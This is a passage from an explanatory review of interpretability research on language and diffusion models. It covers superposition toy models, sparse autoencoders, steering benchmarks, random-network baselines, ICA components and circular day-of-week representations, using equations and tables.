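This shows that the method finds the right space of variations, at least in a simple case, but not that it finds the right individual directions within that space. Within the three dimensions for squares, directions that mix size and colour would score as well as separate directions for each, so the test can't establish whether a particular direction should have its own name.

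### Does a well-named direction control the picture?

Most researchers who name the features of a sparse autoencoder look at the image patches that activate them most, much as Szegedy and colleagues did with the units of a classifier. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen this way can also change a picture as expected. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models. For each feature, they collected 64 patches that activate it strongly, embedded them with a model that puts images and text in one space, and averaged the embeddings. Given a request such as "red dress", they chose the feature whose average embedding best matched the text. They added that feature's direction to the activations in the area of the dress and changed nothing else about the generation.

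Matching the full phrase "red dress" often picked a feature for dresses rather than for redness. Using the older offset method to subtract the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before matching raised the average improvement in one model from 21.8 to 30.6 thousandths of the matching score.

For comparison, they generated a second picture from a prompt that described the desired result and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the direction. This offset is tailored to a single edit. The best single features, each chosen from thousands by its patches alone, without access to the second picture, achieved 78% to 86% of the offset's improvement across three models.

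The figures are somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each edit and counted the one that raised the score most. Even a random direction would probably show an improvement under that rule, and their main comparison doesn't include a random direction. The feature directions also changed the rest of the picture. In the model where the best feature did 86% as well as the custom offset, it changed the rest of the picture more than the offset did (166 against 147 on a measure of visible difference).

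Xu and colleagues suggest that such side effects occur because they choose a feature by what activates it, while its effect on the picture depends on what its direction adds to the activations, and the two may differ. White's GAN had the opposite problem, since adding its smile vector could produce a smile, but the vector could not reliably detect one.

The same study shows that a dictionary can rebuild a network's activations almost perfectly and still provide very few directions that anyone could name, so Goh's reliance on good reconstructions calls for caution. One of the sparse autoencoders explained 99.97% of the variation in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features, and just 0.5% of the features Xu and colleagues sampled had enough patches to be searchable.

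## Superposition and sparse autoencoders in language models

Arora and colleagues described word vectors of 300 numbers with about 2,000 atoms, and Goh argued that a latent vector can hold far more atoms than it has dimensions if only a few are present at once. Neither showed that ordinary training makes a network store features this way. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that it does in networks small enough to draw. They called the arrangement superposition and noted that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about it. The superposition hypothesis is that large networks use it too.

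### Word arithmetic as evidence for directions

The hypothesis builds on an older one, the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions. The first evidence that Elhage and colleagues listed for it was king − man + woman, followed by similar arithmetic on the latent vectors of GANs and by units in image classifiers that respond to something people can name. They gave the word arithmetic as a famous result, with only a brief pointer to criticism of it. The criticism matters less here than it might seem, because the hypothesis doesn't require "queen" to be the nearest word. It requires that an internal vector is roughly a sum with one term per feature,

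$$x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where x₁ is how strongly the first feature is present and w₁ is its direction. Only this sum has to be linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to favour such sums because the next layer computes weighted sums, so it can read a feature stored as a direction in a single step.

The hypothesis has passed at least one serious test. Li and colleagues trained a language model on Othello moves and found that nonlinear probes could read the board state well, but linear probes could not. Neel Nanda then showed that linear probes work if they are trained to detect "a piece of the player to move" instead of "a black piece". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes this as perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the hypothesis, because its prediction contradicted the evidence at the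 time and turned out to be right.

The same episode shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, since researchers can blame any failure on having described the feature wrongly. Elhage and colleagues accepted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, and they were not sure of any definition. They considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "any property people can understand", which excludes properties people have yet to discover. They leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but admitted that this is slightly circular.

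### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model takes a list x of five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, and compresses it to two numbers by multiplying it by a grid of weights W. It then tries to rebuild the original five:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and WᵀW contains the dot products between these directions. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, which is weighted more heavily for some features than for others.

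When most features are present in most inputs, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five in directions that form a regular pentagon.

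Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.31 if they have length 1. Directions that aren't neighbours have a dot product of −0.81. A feature that is present therefore makes its two neighbours look slightly present when they are absent, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. The table shows the effect when every present feature has a strength of 1 and, to keep the numbers simple, every constant in b is −0.31.

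| Features present | Before adding b and applying ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the constant and ReLU remove all the interference but also weaken the signal. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the network outputs neither and outputs feature 2, which is absent.

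Sparsity makes this tolerable because such collisions become rare. If each of the five features is present half the time, independently of the others, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. If each is present 10% of the time, the figure is 20%, and at 1% it is 2%. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a larger space has much more room.

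Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow models gave some features a direction and left the rest out entirely, even though all the features were equally common. Wider models represented more of them, and above a certain width they represented all of them. With n features and E present on average, this width grows roughly as

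$$E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

which is about 265 for their numbers, up to a constant factor. When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to get a direction. If real networks behave like this, some rare features have no direction for anyone to find. That is a big "if", as these models only rebuild lists of artificial features, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

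### Composition, superposition and a warning about cosines

In his 2023 note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Chris Olah separated two ideas that researchers had been calling "distributed representation". He used an example from Thorpe (1989) in which units that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network could have 16 units, one for each combination. With composition, it could instead use eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a red circle turns on "red" and "circle". In the most extreme form of superposition, it could use four units and give each of the 16 combinations its own arbitrary pattern.

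Olah gives Mikolov's word vectors as the classic example of composition, because properties like gender and plurality combine to make a word. Composition lets a network handle combinations it hasn't seen, and superposition lets it store more items than it has units, but the two compete for the same space. A code of m on–off units can represent only m features that combine freely, but exponentially many items that never occur together. Features that combine only occasionally allow a mixture of both, which is the case sparse coding assumes.

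A high cosine can come from a shared feature or from the way the network packed unrelated features together, and a list of nearest neighbours doesn't distinguish the two. In the eight-unit code, a red circle and a red square have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a colour, while a red circle and a blue square have a cosine of 0. The four-unit code might represent a red circle as (1, 1, 0, 0) and a blue square as (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives them a cosine of 0.82 although they share neither colour nor shape. Neighbouring features in the pentagon likewise have a cosine of 0.31 although they are independent.

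Probes have a related problem. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on the 16-unit code by adding up the four units for red shapes, but Olah doesn't think that code has a "red" feature, since the network represents each combination of colour and shape separately.

### From ad hoc experiments to a dictionary

The toy models did not show whether real language models use superposition. In May 2023 Anthropic reported that several ad hoc experiments on real models had given interesting but inconclusive results, and that the team was turning to dictionary learning. Sparse codes of a network's activations sometimes suggested simple interpretations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these were true of the model or were "a convenient lens" that reveals some features and hides others.

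The researchers also didn't know how many atoms the dictionary should have. One proposal was to choose the dictionary that minimized the total information needed to describe both the dictionary and the code. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it can make the code sparser, so the code takes less. On artificial data with 32 dimensions, this method found the true number of atoms. The researchers thought a similar result on real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

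Five months later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a small one-layer language model. Many of the 512 units they studied in that layer were polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition would explain such units, but Bricken and colleagues found that it isn't the only possible cause. For example, a network might have a single unit that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, each followed by a different word. If the unit detects only the first feature, the network predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time, and otherwise three words are equally likely, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit responds to two of the features, two words are always equally likely, for a loss of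 ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even though there is no superposition. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build networks with readable units and looked for directions in trained networks instead.

For an activation vector x, the autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature i is active, and then rebuilds x from the features' directions dᵢ:

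$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights Wₑ, the directions and the constants to reduce

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The second term penalizes nonzero feature values, so most features stay at zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Some features stopped activating on any input during training, and Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

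They had tried classic dictionary learning but rejected it, partly because it didn't scale easily to billions of vectors. They also worried that it was "too strong", because a long search might recover features that the network itself can't access. A network layer computes everything in one pass, as the autoencoder's encoder does. The table compares their main experiment with the one that Arora and colleagues ran on word vectors.

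| | k-SVD on word vectors | Autoencoder on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector represents | A word, regardless of context | One position in one text |
| Number of vectors | Tens of thousands | 8 billion |
| Dimensions | 300 | 512 |
| Atoms or features | About 2,000 | 4,096 |
| Limit on how many are active | Five per word | A penalty on total activity |
| How the weights are found | A greedy search for each vector | One pass through the encoder |
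| Test of effect on the network | None | Change in the predicted next word |

The dictionaries are about equally overcomplete, with seven atoms per dimension for the word vectors and eight for the language model. The larger advances were in the data and the tests. A language model's vector for one position in a text can reflect which sense of "tie" the writer meant, so the dictionary doesn't have to separate a mixture of senses. Training the autoencoder doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so researchers can use that effect as an independent check on the feature's name.

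Bricken and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to judge whether an autoencoder was working, because they could not find a single number that showed it. One of them rated features and units without knowing which was which, and gave the features much higher scores. For a few features, they checked in detail when each was active and how it affected the output. They concluded that the typical feature is interpretable and that the features account for a non-trivial part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether the model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

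*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published at about the same time, used an automated score. One language model explains a feature from example texts, and the explanation is scored by how well it predicts the feature's activations. The scores fell considerably when the researchers tested explanations on randomly chosen texts alone, without adding the ones that activated the feature most. The top examples had therefore made these features seem more interpretable than they were, as had happened with the units of image classifiers. The features still scored higher than the alternatives. The researchers also found that single coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, were no more interpretable than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported the same for image classifiers in 2013, but the result is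 less surprising here because the residual stream has no privileged basis by design.

### Autoencoder features against differences of averages

Autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, and in *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether their features are better than directions from simpler methods. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. A language model wrote texts that contained each concept, and the researchers compared several ways of turning 144 labelled examples into a direction. The simplest was to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, the same kind of subtraction White had used to make his smile vector.

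The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, the researchers added the direction to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. Another model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

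| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained to do both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
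| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |

The gap between 0.695 and 0.917 arose because, for many concepts, the dictionary contained a good detector, but a different feature had the published name that matched the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic names, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns. Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, however. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was nearly the best at detection and among the worst at steering. This fits the distinction Yao and colleagues drew between weights used to read a vector and differences that can be added to one.

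The detection half of the test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as the best autoencoder features, so a direction that tracks only vocabulary could score well on detection.

Defenders of autoencoders replied that the features had been badly chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) proposes selecting features by their "output score", which measures whether a feature promotes the words one would expect from its direction. Dropping features with low scores made steering more successful than dropping the same number at random. Xu and colleagues had a similar diagnosis for image models, where what activates a feature was a poor guide to what it does.

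Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic names with human-written labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking and law, and looked for features whose activity predicted users' tags for the posts. They kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so the better names seem to account for most of the gain.

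These results are compatible with AxBench because the two experiments chose their concepts differently. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts and then looked for matching directions, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched about 131,000 features and many tags for pairs that fit well and tested only those. Their experiment shows that some features have names that correctly describe both what they detect and what effect they have. It doesn't help someone who needs a direction for a concept outside the best matches, whereas a difference of averages can supply one for any concept with labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen see steering more as a way to check a feature's meaning than as a practical tool, and call it a form of "controlled" damage to the model.

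### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Elman never ran his cluster analysis on an untrained network, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the equivalent test for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made a second version of each by replacing its weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomized models. For a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, they used a language model to write an explanation of each feature, and tested how well the explanation predicted which words in new texts activate it.

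In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests that the random network scored well because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can then find a unit for that word, and an explanation such as "the word 'after'" will be correct. The score measures how well the explanation fits the unit and doesn't measure what the network learned.

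Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activate each feature. Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract. In the smallest models, the random version also scored clearly lower than the trained one, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that a similar score separated trained from random one-layer models.

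Heap and colleagues also applied sparse autoencoders to GloVe word vectors. The GloVe vectors were easier to describe with a sparse code than random vectors with the same mean and variance, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features. Passing either the GloVe or the random vectors through a small untrained network made them easier to describe sparsely. So when a sparse code fits well, the sparsity may come partly from the architecture, even without training. Goh had asked whether sparse structure comes from the data or from features of the network such as ReLU, and this result is some evidence for the latter. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on them.

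*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, includes a similar comparison between trained and random versions of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Autoencoders did better on the trained model on most measures, but only slightly better on automated explanations. They did better on the random model on one test, targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the features most associated with a concept lowers the accuracy of a probe for that concept more than the accuracy of probes for other concepts.

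*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that good reconstruction is not enough to establish that a dictionary is right. Its first experiments used artificial data whose true features were known. Each vector had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each vector, recovered 43%. The test was hard because, by Guo and colleagues' formula, 20 out of 3,200 features need a width of roughly 100, so the data were near the point where a network would stop representing every feature. It was not impossible, since the fourth design recovered 99.9% of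 the features when all were equally common.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. The table gives some of their results for two autoencoder designs, one per row.

| | Fully trained | Directions kept near a random start | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts, such as a city's country | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

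Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained autoencoders. That is true mainly of the second column, and the fully random versions were clearly worse on both measures. The directions in the second column were not fully random, because training could change each one as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If r is the starting point and t is any direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6t meets this requirement and has a cosine of 0.6 with t. The best match to t among 73,728 purely random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1. Training can therefore move every direction a long way towards a real feature.

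The random versions still did surprisingly well. When an untrained encoder determined which texts activated each feature, about 30% of the features had explanations that were right more than 70% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the best examples from such an autoencoder would find plenty of convincing features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

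### "King" and "queen" without a dictionary

Independent component analysis can look for interpretable directions with less computation than sparse autoencoders. Words' scores on a random direction roughly follow a bell curve because the direction mixes many features, while scores on a direction that responds strongly to only a few words are distributed very differently. The method shifts and rescales the data, then rotates the axes to make the scores as far from a bell curve as possible. It can't find more directions than the data has dimensions, but it doesn't require a large dictionary. One published set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

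Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied the method to three language models. In the embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B, "king" and "queen" both score highly on a component that Liu and Han named "Royal". "Queen" also scores highly on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", and "king" on "Letter K". "Father" has "Men, Male" among its main components, but "king" doesn't. On this account, the offset from "king" to "queen" adds femaleness and changes the initial letter, and only the added femaleness is related to the offset from "man" to "woman". This would help to explain why real offsets are similar but not parallel. However, Liu and Han list only the five largest components for each word, and they chose the words because they were familiar.

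Annotators also tried to name 150 components drawn at random, and named 127 with high confidence. For each of these, a second annotator wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and judged 121 of the names supported and six partly supported. For example, a component named "After" had a score of −22.7 for "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". This tests selectivity directly, unlike reading top examples. But the annotators didn't try to name any random directions, so there is no baseline to compare the 127 with.

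The components also separate the meanings of "bank" by context. In a paragraph that used the word four times, the four embeddings were necessarily identical. But in later layers of GPT-2, finance components became prominent for a bank where someone deposits a check, and components for water and places became prominent for a grassy bank. The last use, "then a bank of earth", still activated finance components, because the preceding text mentioned counters and vaults and the model had not yet processed "of earth".

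Liu and Han report that their components are about as useful as autoencoder features for predicting concepts, and better in targeted probe perturbation when they remove only a few features. The second result is weak evidence. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined the *SAEBench* measures and found targeted probe perturbation too unreliable to use, and autoencoders trained on a random network had already scored better on it than those trained on a real one. Many of Liu and Han's components were moderately similar to a published autoencoder feature. Since the two methods optimise different things, the overlap is some evidence that both detect structure in the model.

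### Features that are not single directions

All these methods look for features one direction at a time, but some properties need more than one dimension to represent. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. By changing the models' activations, they showed that two of the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

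Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on the direction that points to Monday, so no name for that direction alone could describe what the model represents. Comparing offsets also fails, because Monday to Tuesday is the same relation as Thursday to Friday, but the two offsets have a cosine of −0.90 and point in nearly opposite directions. Each step is the same rotation, a seventh of a turn, which a test for parallel offsets would miss.

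Circles can be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, because a plane is still a linear structure and a model could represent a circle as one two-dimensional feature. They are a problem for the narrower idea that every feature is a single direction. It can also be unclear whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature or several features with one direction each. For example, the possible angles of a curve form a circle, but researchers found that image classifiers detect curves with about ten units that each respond to a limited range of angles. A toy model that Anthropic trained on features arranged around a circle also broke the circle into separate pieces, though the researchers warned that this might partly reflect a failure of training.

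A sparse autoencoder is likely to split a circular representation into pieces, even if the network uses it as a whole. Each feature has one direction and can only be added in positive amounts, so covering the circle takes several features, each active along part of it. For the days of the week, someone reading the examples that most activate each feature could correctly name one "Monday" and another "Tuesday" without noticing that the days are arranged in order around the circle.
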